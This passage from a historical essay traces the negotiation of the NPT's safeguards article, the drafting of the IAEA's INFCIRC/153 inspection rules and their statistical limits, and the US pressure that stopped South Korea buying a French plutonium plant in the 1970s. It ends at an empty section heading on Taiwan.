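Neither delegation had permission to change its government's position, so they agreed that the Americans would report the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets would report it to Moscow as an American one. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967), sent on 1 September, accordingly describes a compromise offered on the initiative of the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin. William Foster, the head of the American delegation, separately told Secretary of State Dean Rusk what had happened. According to Timerbaev, the trick almost failed in Moscow when the American ambassador mentioned the "Roshchin plan" to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who knew the same text as the "Foster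 plan".

The telegram also shows how the deadlines came about. The Americans wanted to give Euratom a three-year transition, while the Soviet delegation's instructions allowed only eighteen months. The two sides settled on a timetable based on the Latin American treaty, with 180 days to begin negotiating an agreement and eighteen months to finish it, or about two years in all. Ten days later, Bunn and two Soviet negotiators agreed that Article III could set only general principles, and they deliberately left the exact terms of inspection to later talks with the IAEA.

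### The last four months

The text of 1 September still troubled America's allies. It required states to accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", which Germany thought left no room for Euratom's own system. It also extended the procedures to facilities as well as nuclear material. Germany and Japan feared that the text would freeze the IAEA's existing rules, and Italy thought it still contained a guillotine.

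In late October Euratom's five non-nuclear members (all except France) agreed on five principles:

- Safeguards should apply to nuclear material and not to facilities.
- In their countries, safeguards would rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
- The IAEA would verify Euratom's system, in a way that the two agencies would negotiate.
- Fuel supplies to Euratom would continue in the meantime.
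- Nothing in Article III, such as a deadline, should weaken Euratom's position in those negotiations.

On 2 November the United States gave the Soviet delegation a revised draft that met most of these demands. States would now accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA, and the draft no longer included the sentence extending the procedures to facilities.

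Roshchin called the new wording evasive, because nobody could tell what kind of safeguards the later talks would produce. He also objected to dropping the sentence on facilities, because a country might build a plant and declare no material in it, on the pretext that the plant was for export. The American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, found it incredible that a state would say this about a major industrial installation. Gromyko complained that Euratom wanted inspection "en famille" and that the IAEA would only check papers. By the middle of November the two sides were disputing the order of a few words, and British officials thought they were very close to agreement.

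As the deadlock continued, some American officials were ready to give up binding inspections. On 5 December Philip Farley of the State Department proposed an article that would merely recognise safeguards as desirable and urge states to work towards them. He argued that the binding version added only "marginal additional assurance", because it covered only the facilities that states declared and would not stop a secret programme, and a state that wanted the bomb could withdraw from the treaty. He thought it odd for the superpowers to hold up the treaty over a provision that neither needed for its own security.

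The arms control agency disagreed. It argued that states with hostile neighbours needed assurance that those neighbours were keeping the treaty, and that suspicion was one of the main pressures to build a bomb. Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel unless inspectors could visit Israeli plants. Inspections in Eastern Europe would also put pressure on Moscow to accept them at home. Besides, the congressional committee on atomic energy strongly supported safeguards.

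The binding article survived. Farley was right about its main weakness, as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme showed in 1991. But under his alternative, the IAEA would have had no treaty obligation to rely on, even at declared plants.

On 18 January 1968 the two governments presented a complete draft. Its safeguards article is almost identical to the American text of 2 November, which Moscow had rejected in November and again in December. Timerbaev explains that the Soviet government expected this wording would still bring IAEA controls into West Germany. It also thought France, Belgium and the Netherlands had their own reasons to watch German nuclear activities.

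### Trade secrets and the offer to open civilian plants

West Germany and Japan objected that foreign inspectors could steal industrial secrets. The nuclear powers would have no inspectors in their own civilian plants, so their companies would not face the same risk. Timerbaev came to think that governments often used this argument to hide a reluctance to give up the bomb, which they could not respectably admit. He may be right about some of them, but the commercial worry was common enough among industrialised countries to influence several parts of the treaty.

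Article III limits safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a state is keeping its obligations under the treaty. Inspections must also avoid hampering economic or technological development. In the preamble, the parties support research on safeguarding the flow of nuclear material with instruments "at certain strategic points".

This last passage was a promise to develop better verification technology, but much of the pressure for it came from governments that wanted less intrusive inspections. In February 1967 West German officials set a goal of replacing inspectors where possible with automatic devices at key points in the fuel cycle. Brandt told the Bundestag in April that monitoring nuclear material at a few such points would be enough. The German research centre at Karlsruhe was already studying how to simplify safeguards in this way. If instruments measured what entered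 and left a plant, foreign inspectors might not need to walk around inside.

The United States and Britain also tried to answer the complaint about unequal treatment. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that, once safeguards under the treaty applied elsewhere, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those of direct importance to national security. Britain made a similar offer a few days later. The Soviet Union refused to do the same.

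The offers had little value as verification, since the treaty allows Britain and the United States to have nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, compared them to letting a traveller choose which suitcases customs officers may open. He also doubted that the agency would spend much money on inspections without practical value. Britain's formal agreement took until 1978 and the American one until 1980, and the IAEA has inspected only a small number of plants under such arrangements. The offers worked better as diplomacy. Brandt called Johnson's announcement a significant step towards equality, and Italy's president welcomed it at once.

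### What the final text requires

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. The duty is binding, but its content depends on that agreement, and nobody had written one when states began signing the treaty in 1968.

The safeguards must cover much more than under the older rules: all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. A state can no longer offer one reactor for inspection and withhold another. But because the requirement is limited to peaceful activities, it doesn't cover the fuel in a submarine reactor, which is military equipment. The treaty doesn't ban such reactors either, because they aren't weapons. The two superpowers discussed this gap during the negotiations and accepted it.

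The article requires agreements to follow the IAEA's "safeguards system", wording that might have tied the treaty to the rules of 1965. When Fisher introduced the text, he said that it did not, and that the IAEA could revise its rules without an amendment to the treaty. The British disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, supported this reading a few days later and expected the system to develop with experience, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). This flexibility was perhaps the most useful result of leaving the matter open, because amending the treaty itself would be very difficult. Every party with a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors can veto an amendment.

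A separate paragraph bars parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing fissile material, to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under safeguards. The negotiators did not list such equipment because compiling a list could have delayed the treaty. Supplier countries drew one up in the early 1970s. The paragraph does not require the buyer to accept inspections at its other plants, so countries that stayed outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, could import safeguarded equipment while running uninspected facilities.

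The deadlines ran from the treaty's entry into force on 5 March 1970. Its original parties had until 1 September 1970 to begin talks with the IAEA, and eighteen months from the start of talks to bring an agreement into force, which meant 1 March 1972 at the latest. A state that ratified after September 1970 had to begin talks by the day it ratified and had the same eighteen months. The final text dropped the automatic step in the American draft of March 1967, so a state that missed its deadline would be in breach of the treaty, but the IAEA would not gain a right to enter its plants.

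### How far verification existed in 1968

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and states signed it before they had agreed how to verify it. The IAEA had no procedures for tracking nuclear material through a country's entire fuel cycle, from raw uranium to used fuel. In April 1970, a month after the treaty entered into force, the IAEA's board set up a committee to write them. The committee finished the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, the following year. The instruments that the treaty's preamble called for were still a subject of research.

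American officials seem to have known that the existing safeguards system might not hold up well under scrutiny. In April 1967 the Soviet representative at the IAEA proposed a committee to make safeguards more effective before the agency took on the new treaty. Washington told its own representative that openly examining their effectiveness would be premature while the whole world was watching. That September the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, assured member states that the current system would let the agency do the job.

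Some verification existed before anyone signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had a founding treaty that provided for inspections, and it had inspectors and rules for several kinds of facility. American inspectors had been visiting reactors abroad for years, and Euratom had its own inspection service. Bunn says that the IAEA's safeguards were the only international nuclear inspection system that both superpowers had helped to create, and this is largely why the negotiators chose them.

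The treaty signed in 1968 left two inspection problems open. The first was how to extend a familiar method, counting nuclear material at known sites, from single facilities to whole countries. This was a large task, but it did not require a new kind of inspection, and the rules of 1971 dealt with it. The second was how to cover things that the method could not reach, such as a secret plant or a weapon design passed from one government to another. The negotiators signed the treaty without a solution to this second problem.

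### Signing without ratifying

Like the test-ban treaties, the NPT bound a state only after it ratified, and Euratom's members used the time between signing and ratifying to their advantage.

The United States and its allies had been discussing delayed ratification since at least the autumn of 1967. In September Foster pointed out that Euratom's members could start talks with the IAEA immediately and withhold ratification if the talks became difficult. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg later proposed to declare, when they signed, that they would not ratify until Euratom had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. At the end of October the United States told its allies that they were free to do this. The U.S. Department of State's history shows that the Americans presented delay as a protection for the allies to get them to let the negotiations with Moscow go ahead.

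Events followed this plan closely. Bunn records that the five non-nuclear members signed the treaty and then put off ratification while the IAEA negotiated its new rules. Because they could stay out if the rules did not suit them, they had considerable influence over the text of INFCIRC/153. They ratified in 1975, but Timerbaev dates the start of IAEA safeguards in Euratom countries to 1978. Japan, which shared many of their objections, ratified in 1976.

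Some of the world's largest civilian nuclear programmes were therefore not bound until their governments knew what inspection would involve. Euratom's inspectors continued to monitor their material in the meantime. Canada and Sweden, which also had advanced nuclear industries, took the risk of ratifying before the treaty entered into force, when its inspection rules did not yet exist. They could still negotiate the details of their own inspection agreements, and any party may withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

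The delay hurt the Soviet Union, which had agreed to vague wording in 1968 largely to get international inspectors into West Germany. It then waited ten years for them to start work.

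## How nuclear inspections were built after 1970

The IAEA's Board of Governors met in Vienna on 1 and 2 April 1970 and created the committee that would write the NPT's inspection rules. Any member state could take part.

Some governments wanted the committee to do much more. *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970), written by American diplomats, describes a Spanish proposal to revise the agency's safeguards as a whole. India tried to merge it with the narrower plan of the United States, Britain and Italy. Brazil and Argentina were enthusiastic, in the diplomats' view because they wanted the IAEA to have little to do with the NPT. None of these four countries had joined the treaty. The Americans and their partners kept the NPT agreements as the committee's first task by promising that it would consider the wider implications afterwards. Their timetable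 called for an initial report by 25 August, a week before the treaty's first parties had to begin talks with the agency. The treaty's deadline probably helped them, since a general revision could have taken years.

### What the governments wanted

Nearly 50 states took part in the committee. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), they held 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971 and settled every difficult point without a vote. The IAEA published the result as INFCIRC/153, the model for what are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

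*Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971), by West Germany's representative in Vienna, groups the participants by what they stood to lose. Countries that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted to finish quickly and meet its deadlines. Some others would have been content to apply the existing rules. Industrial countries that had signed but not ratified wanted new rules and were able to wait for them. Governments outside the treaty and several developing countries inside it mainly wanted to avoid paying for its inspections.

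Australia, an industrial country that had signed but not yet ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, hoped to limit inspections. The Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) asked for a right to reject any inspector at any time without giving reasons. It also asked that a state be allowed to withhold a plant's design, or refuse entry, if it thought disclosure would hurt its commercial interests. Inspectors would then measure only what entered and left the plant.

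Australia got part of what it asked for. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the official text of INFCIRC/153, a state may object to an inspector at any time, but the agency can take repeated refusals to its Board. A state must provide design information, but it can keep sensitive drawings on its own premises and let the agency study them there. It can also ask the agency to draw an accounting boundary around a secret process step. The agreement leaves mines out of the system entirely, as Australia had requested.

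Cost was another reason for new rules. The older system tracked all nuclear material, even small quantities, indefinitely. The Australian Government's *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) warned that extending this method to the world's growing nuclear industry could become extremely expensive and probably inefficient. The committee responded by concentrating inspections on material that a state could readily turn into weapons. It also limited what poorer members would pay.

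Japan's main demand was that if the IAEA was going to check Euratom's accounts instead of keeping its own, it should do the same for Japan. The committee resolved this by requiring every state to set up a national system of accounting for nuclear material and having the IAEA verify that system's findings. Ungerer thought this would prevent large differences between Euratom's members and everyone else, and save the agency money.

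It also created a risk that the IAEA would accept a government's word about itself. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing alongside Ungerer, stressed that a judgment that no nuclear material has been diverted must rest on objective evidence and not on information from the inspected party. The agreement therefore gives inspectors the right to make their own measurements.

Peter Kelly, a British participant, recalled that the delegates finished by singing a "Safeguards' Song" with the chorus "We Agree!" But Japan's Ryukichi Imai wrote that several times the delegates had not shared the same understanding of what they had agreed to, partly because they ran short of time. The NPT had already postponed the inspection rules to this later agreement, and the delegates left a great deal to "subsidiary arrangements", the detailed documents that the IAEA would negotiate with each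 state. Disputes over the agreement's meaning continued. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) records that a detailed American review of the negotiating history was completed in 1984 and stayed classified until 1996.

### Why inspectors may go only to agreed points

On a routine visit, IAEA inspectors may see the plant's records but may enter only the "strategic points" listed in the subsidiary arrangements. These are the places where they can most easily measure, contain or watch nuclear material, such as the door of a storage area or the tank where dissolved fuel enters a process. Kratzer explained that this restriction helps protect the trade secrets that West Germany and Japan had worried about, and keeps inspectors from interfering with the plant's work.

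Inspectors have wider access at the start. Until the agency and the state agree on the strategic points, inspectors may go anywhere that the state's first report, or an inspection arising from it, shows there is nuclear material. This gives the state a reason to finish the detailed negotiations.

The committee also capped inspections, measured in inspection days. One inspector on site for up to eight hours counts as one day. The cap for a reactor is 50 days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is at least 450 days a year and rises with the amount of material. These caps allow the agency generous access to the most dangerous plants, but the agreement requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum that will do the job.

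If routine visits do not give the agency enough information, it can request a special inspection and seek access to other places. It must first consult the state and obtain its agreement, but if the state refuses, the agency's Board can demand urgent action. The agency could therefore look beyond the agreed points, but it was cautious and unlikely to do so often. Its routine visits missed Iraq's secret programme, which was discovered later.

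### An aim that inspectors could measure

INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or to "purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Because the definition includes "purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to prove that a government is building a bomb, only that enough plutonium is missing and nobody can explain where it went.

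The earlier rules had no explicit technical objective. The committee could hardly promise that no material would ever go missing, since measurements always contain errors. It also could hardly promise that the agency would stop a theft by a government, since inspectors have no power to do so. Imai argued that safeguards should discourage diversion without trying to catch a state "red-handed". Kratzer added that no system was completely certain to detect diversion. An objective based on quantities and times was more modest, and the agency could plan inspections around it.

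But the 1971 text gave no figures for "timely" or "significant". In a booklet on the aims and limits of its safeguards, the IAEA (1983) says it gave its Board provisional figures in the report on its work in 1977. It also admits that physics alone could not determine them. Someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable, as in the argument over whether a test ban needed three or seven inspections.

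A significant quantity is the amount of nuclear material with which a weapon cannot be ruled out. It allows for the material that a weapon maker would lose in processing. Detection times are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon's metal parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | IAEA timeliness goal, 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal | 2–3 weeks |
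| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal | 2–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 2–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | About a year | About a year |

The figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium come from a United Nations report of October 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. They were called provisional, but the IAEA kept them in its 2022 glossary, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

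The IAEA conceded in 1983 that a country with highly sophisticated techniques could make a bomb with significantly less material than these amounts. On the other hand, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the conversion times assume a cheating state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested the processes, and has built the rest of the weapon. For such a state, even a detection time of two or three weeks could be too long, since it might need only seven days to make the metal parts.

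### An inspection from beginning to end

A state first declares all the nuclear material under safeguards in a report to the IAEA, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. Inspectors check the list, and the agency turns it into a single inventory for the country.

The state also describes the design of each plant to the agency, and for a new plant it must do so as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. The agency uses the description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", which work like separate accounts at a bank, and to choose where to measure material entering and leaving each one. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the description.

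The plant's operator then keeps the accounts. The state reports changes every month, and the operator periodically stops to take a physical inventory, measuring everything that is actually there. The comparison between the books and the physical inventory gives the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + material added − material removed − closing inventory

If a fuel plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 880 kg, its books should show 420 kg at the end. If the operator finds only 417 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That might be plutonium stuck in pipes, an error in a scale, or the beginning of a theft. The figure means little unless the agency knows how accurate the measurements were, so INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

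This method, material accountancy, is the main safeguard in the agreement. Inspectors test the accounts during visits by comparing the state's reports with the plant's own records, counting containers, checking the calibration of instruments and measuring some of the material themselves. They can watch the operator take samples and obtain duplicates for analysis. They may not run equipment, and a government official may accompany them. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice at most others, but it can make some routine visits without warning.

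Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. If they have measured and sealed a container, and the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure the container again. By 1983 the agency had automatic cameras photographing the ponds where reactors store used fuel. Inspectors reviewed the film every two or three months to see whether anyone had removed fuel without reporting it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the NPT agreements explicitly provide for such measures.

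At the end, the IAEA tells the state what it has concluded for each material balance area. If the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, its Board may report this to the United Nations Security Council, without having to show that a diversion did take place. By 1983 the director general had told the Board only twice that the agency was temporarily unable to give the required assurance. Both cases arose under the pre-NPT type of agreement, and the agency later resolved them.

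The agency also said that it had never had to report a diversion in twenty years of inspections. This is reassuring about the plants it visited, but weak evidence that inspectors would have caught a diversion. The record would be the same whether inspections had deterred cheating at declared plants or nobody had tried to cheat.

### How many containers to check

Measuring every container in a large store would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg, one significant quantity, could replace four of them with dummies.

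Let N be the number of containers, d the number of dummies and n the number that the inspector checks. The chance of missing any one dummy is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the agency will accept a risk β of missing them all, the number to check is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 200, d = 4 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 87.5, so the inspector must check 88 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. A 95 per cent chance would take 106. The IAEA said in 1983 that it aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with less than a 5 per cent probability of a false alarm.

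The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises a dummy when checking it. A cleverer cheat could take half the plutonium from eight containers. The inspector would then need to check only about 50, but would need an instrument that could detect that half was missing. If the cheat took 40 grams from every container, checking any one of them could expose the theft, but only if the inspector could measure its contents to better than 2 per cent. The number of visits the agency needs therefore depends on the quality of its instruments.

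### What the accounts can miss

Reactors suit this kind of checking because their fuel comes in large, numbered pieces. Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder are harder to check. The IAEA reported in 1983 that measurement uncertainty was generally around 1 per cent of the material measured.

A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year might have a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg, in its annual balance. Even if nobody took anything, the accounts would rarely come out at exactly zero. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the agency would have to set its alarm threshold at about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg.

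If 132 kg disappeared, measurement errors would push the result below the alarm threshold half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be 1.65 standard errors larger, for a total of about 3.3 times 80 kg, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than no loss.

A state that tried to remove 264 kg of plutonium might be noticed, because it would have to get the material past cameras, seals and perhaps inspectors who are there all the time. But in 1983 the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate the overall chance of detection at a plant that combined these measures with accounting, so nobody could say how much they added.

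More frequent inventories would help against a sudden theft, but a proper inventory requires the operator to stop production and clean out the equipment. The agency found that most operators were reluctant to do this more than once or twice a year. Inventories every seven to ten days, to match the conversion time for plutonium metal, would have left no time for production. As an alternative, the agency was studying "near-real-time" accounting, in which instruments and computers estimate the material inside a running plant.

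The IAEA also adjusted its goals to what it could achieve. At a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium, it accepted an inspection goal of up to five significant quantities. It argued that a state would still have to enrich this uranium or put it through a reactor, which would create other opportunities for detection. This argument is reasonable for low-enriched uranium but much weaker for plutonium, which needs neither step. The largest plutonium plants were then in countries that already had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA was not inspecting them.

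Japan later provided a practical example of the problem. According to CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, the country's small plant at Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, while operators of the new plant at Rokkasho planned to separate about 3.5 tonnes during tests alone. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, adds that discrepancies of less than 8 kg a year can add up to more than 8 kg over several years. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* traces this line of criticism to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The US Office of Technology Assessment, as quoted in Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk*, found that the agency had not demonstrated that it could safeguard large facilities.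 So more than twenty years after the NPT was signed, even the familiar task of counting declared material was unfinished at the largest plants.

### Where the tools came from

Research on better instruments began before the treaty was signed. In 1966 the physicist Robert Keepin started a programme at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to measure nuclear material without opening its container or destroying a sample. Chemical analysis is accurate, but taking samples and sending them to a laboratory is too slow for an inspector who has 88 sealed containers to check.

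The Los Alamos methods, called non-destructive assay, use the radiation the material gives off. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays with characteristic energies, so a detector can identify them through the wall of a container. Some forms of plutonium also split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment. By counting neutrons that arrive together, an instrument can separate them from the background and estimate how much plutonium is inside. Uranium-235 emits few neutrons on its own, so researchers can send neutrons into the container to cause fissions and count the neutrons those fissions release.

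By 1967, a group led by Wolf Häfele at Karlsruhe was researching strategic points. The group treated the nuclear industry as a flow of material through a series of closed sections, with measurements at their boundaries. The idea appeared in the treaty's preamble and then became the rule on routine access in INFCIRC/153.

The prospect of a treaty probably encouraged both programmes and plainly influenced the direction of the German one, but the researchers began work before governments signed. They were also improving a kind of measurement that nuclear plants already made for commercial and safety reasons. The treaty's negotiators could reasonably expect better tools, though they could not know how good they would be.

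Much of the practical work came after 1970. The IAEA had to train people for a new profession, write procedures and turn laboratory instruments into equipment that inspectors could carry from plant to plant. By the end of the 1970s, Los Alamos had built portable neutron counters for inspectors. In 1983 the agency was still waiting for some surveillance equipment that had been in development for years, and it had only recently acquired its own computer for safeguards data.

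INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to take full account of new safeguards technology and to review its arrangements at each plant as technology and experience develop. The agency and a state can agree to change the subsidiary arrangements without amending the agreement itself, but the agency cannot change them without the state's consent.

### West Germany, Japan and the growth of the system

Euratom and its members negotiated their agreement with the IAEA after INFCIRC/153 was ready. They signed it in April 1973, and it took effect in February 1977. The agreement follows INFCIRC/153 but builds on Euratom's existing inspections. IAEA inspectors do some of their checks by observing Euratom's inspectors at work, and they may also take their own measurements. American officials had suggested a similar arrangement during the treaty negotiations, with Euratom as bookkeeper and the IAEA as outside auditor.

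West Germany therefore came under the new system in 1977, more than eight years after the NPT opened for signature. Inspectors also needed detailed arrangements for individual plants, which may explain why Timerbaev gives the later date of 1978. Japan's agreement took effect in December 1977 and copies Euratom's in many respects. Both agreements let the IAEA vary its inspection effort according to how well the national or regional accounting system works.

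The agency's workload grew fastest after these countries joined. By the end of 1982 it had safeguards agreements in force with 90 states, which by its own estimate covered more than 98 per cent of the nuclear facilities outside the countries with nuclear weapons. That year it carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities, and its inspectors applied or checked 6,000 seals. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

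The safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million in 1970 to $31 million in 1982. The IAEA valued the later figure at about $6.3 million in 1970 dollars, so the real increase was roughly fivefold. This is good evidence that a commitment can bring an inspection system money and legal authority. The IAEA said that the NPT had given its safeguards great impetus, but also that having a working system in the late 1960s had made the treaty easier to agree.

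Many states did not meet their treaty obligations on time. At the end of 1982, 38 of the treaty's 118 non-nuclear parties had still not concluded the safeguards agreements it required. As far as the agency knew, none of the 38 had significant nuclear activities.

The IAEA's funding did not keep up with its inspection workload. The agency and each state agree on how many days of routine inspection a plant should receive in a year. Inspectors carried out only 39 per cent of the agreed days in 1979 and about 54 per cent in 1981. The agency gave priority to plants that held or could make weapon-usable material and reduced visits to some others.

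## South Korea and Taiwan: what restrained states while inspection was weak

While the IAEA was still short of inspectors, South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies, each looked for ways to build a nuclear bomb. South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975. Taiwan had ratified it in 1970. Both governments eventually stopped, and declassified American records show who detected their efforts and what made them stop.

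### South Korea's plan to buy a plutonium plant

President Park Chung-hee doubted that the United States would keep defending South Korea. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there, and the collapse of South Vietnam in 1975 deepened his doubts. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes the resulting weapons programme using a CIA report of June 1978. One physicist, helped by an explosives technician, began work on a bomb design in 1972. In December 1974 Park authorised a larger effort, which became part of Project 890. About fifty people worked on the warhead, but the CIA thought the group "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and made little progress. More than 250 worked on a missile with a range of 350 kilometres.

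The programme also needed plutonium. South Korea was building power reactors but had no plant to separate plutonium from their used fuel, so it arranged to buy one from France. American officials calculated that the plant, though small, could produce 20 kg in a year of uninterrupted running, two and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. South Korea also wanted a Canadian research reactor of the type that had made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

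Park failed to keep his nuclear weapons program secret. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, begins with an embassy telegram of July 1974 reporting a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted a bomb. One source, a Foreign Ministry official, disclosed that the defence ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT. By November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. During talks about rules for nuclear exporters, a French diplomat confirmed the sale of the plutonium plant. IAEA inspectors played no part in these disclosures, and could hardly have done so, because the plant did not yet exist.

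### A purchase that the treaty allowed

The NPT let South Korea own a reprocessing plant as long as it was under safeguards, which Seoul was willing to accept. The IAEA's Board approved a safeguards agreement for the French sale in September 1975 (Choi and Lee 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). The secret warhead work was much harder to reconcile with the treaty, but safeguards tracked nuclear material and gave inspectors no way to look for drawings or tests of explosives.

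Washington therefore had to decide whether the treaty was enough. In July 1975 Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger he could press Seoul to cancel the plant, or rely on South Korea's NPT obligations, IAEA inspections and the exporters' new rules (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*). They warned that some members of Congress saw such undertakings as "paper assurances", and that South Korea's neighbours would take the plant as a sign of a weapons programme whatever inspectors reported. They were also pessimistic about pressure, because even if it worked, South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb, and could find another supplier or build its own plant later.

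Kissinger chose pressure. A South Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors as well as the IAEA's. Myron Kratzer, who had explained the new inspection rules in 1971 and was now at the State Department, replied that Washington's basic concern was a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea, not the efficacy of safeguards. His answer makes sense because a state can quickly turn separated plutonium into weapon parts.

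### How Washington stopped the sale

In August 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel its purchase from France. His main threat concerned loan credits for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. Congress was unlikely to approve the credits if the purchase went ahead. They were worth $249 million, according to a State Department memorandum released by the National Security Archive.

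South Korea refused twice, in September and later in the autumn. Its officials said the plant was for study and training, and asked why Washington objected when Japan was buying a much larger one from France without having ratified the NPT. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. He reported privately that the South Koreans resented the unequal treatment. They had a point, since the United States was enforcing a rule that the treaty did not contain. It applied that rule to one ally and not another, based on its own view of the danger.

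Other suppliers made the pressure more effective. Canada had already made ratification of the NPT a condition for selling Seoul a power reactor, and it now linked that sale to the French plant too. France was harder to persuade, because its atomic energy commission wanted the business and its president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, did not want to be seen cancelling a contract on American orders. He asked Washington to get South Korea to withdraw, and meanwhile delayed his approval. Choi and Lee connect his cooperation to negotiations in which France was seeking American help with ballistic missiles and a powerful computer. If they are right, the United States kept South Korea from getting the bomb partly by helping France improve its nuclear weapons.

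In December Kissinger approved an approach to the South Korean prime minister, and then to Park if that failed (Lord and Miller, 1975, *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*). Park cancelled the purchase on 22 January 1976, according to the chronology in the Wilson Center's *The Carter Chill*. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow" (quoted in History News Network, *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*).

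South Korea's nuclear weapons program, Project 890, continued until December 1976, when President Park Chung-hee suspended it after American officials told his government that the project was threatening the alliance. Missile work resumed in September 1977, after President Carter ordered plans for withdrawing American nuclear weapons from South Korea. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was working on a bomb design or trying to get enrichment or reprocessing plants, though the former warhead designers were still working on high explosives. General Chun Doo-hwan ended what was left of the program after he seized power in 1980 and needed American recognition.

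Historians explain Park's retreat in different ways. Choi and Lee emphasise that he realised France would never deliver the plant. Hayes and Moon give most weight to American reassurance, including the huge show of force after North Korea killed two American soldiers in August 1976. The CIA also mentioned that the weapons team had performed poorly and that South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb. These explanations are compatible, and none involves an inspector catching South Korea in a violation.

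The treaty still seems to have restricted what Park could do. The Korea Times (2008) describes a letter in South Korean records in which an ambassador estimated that Canadian reactors could supply three to six weapons a year, but thought this would be impossible if the country came under international uranium controls. Burr also thinks that Seoul could hardly have produced plutonium without IAEA inspectors noticing, and that the last steps to a weapon would have meant renouncing the treaty and causing a crisis with Washington. So even weak inspection made the plan riskier, mainly because getting caught could have damaged the alliance.

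### Taiwan's repeated promises

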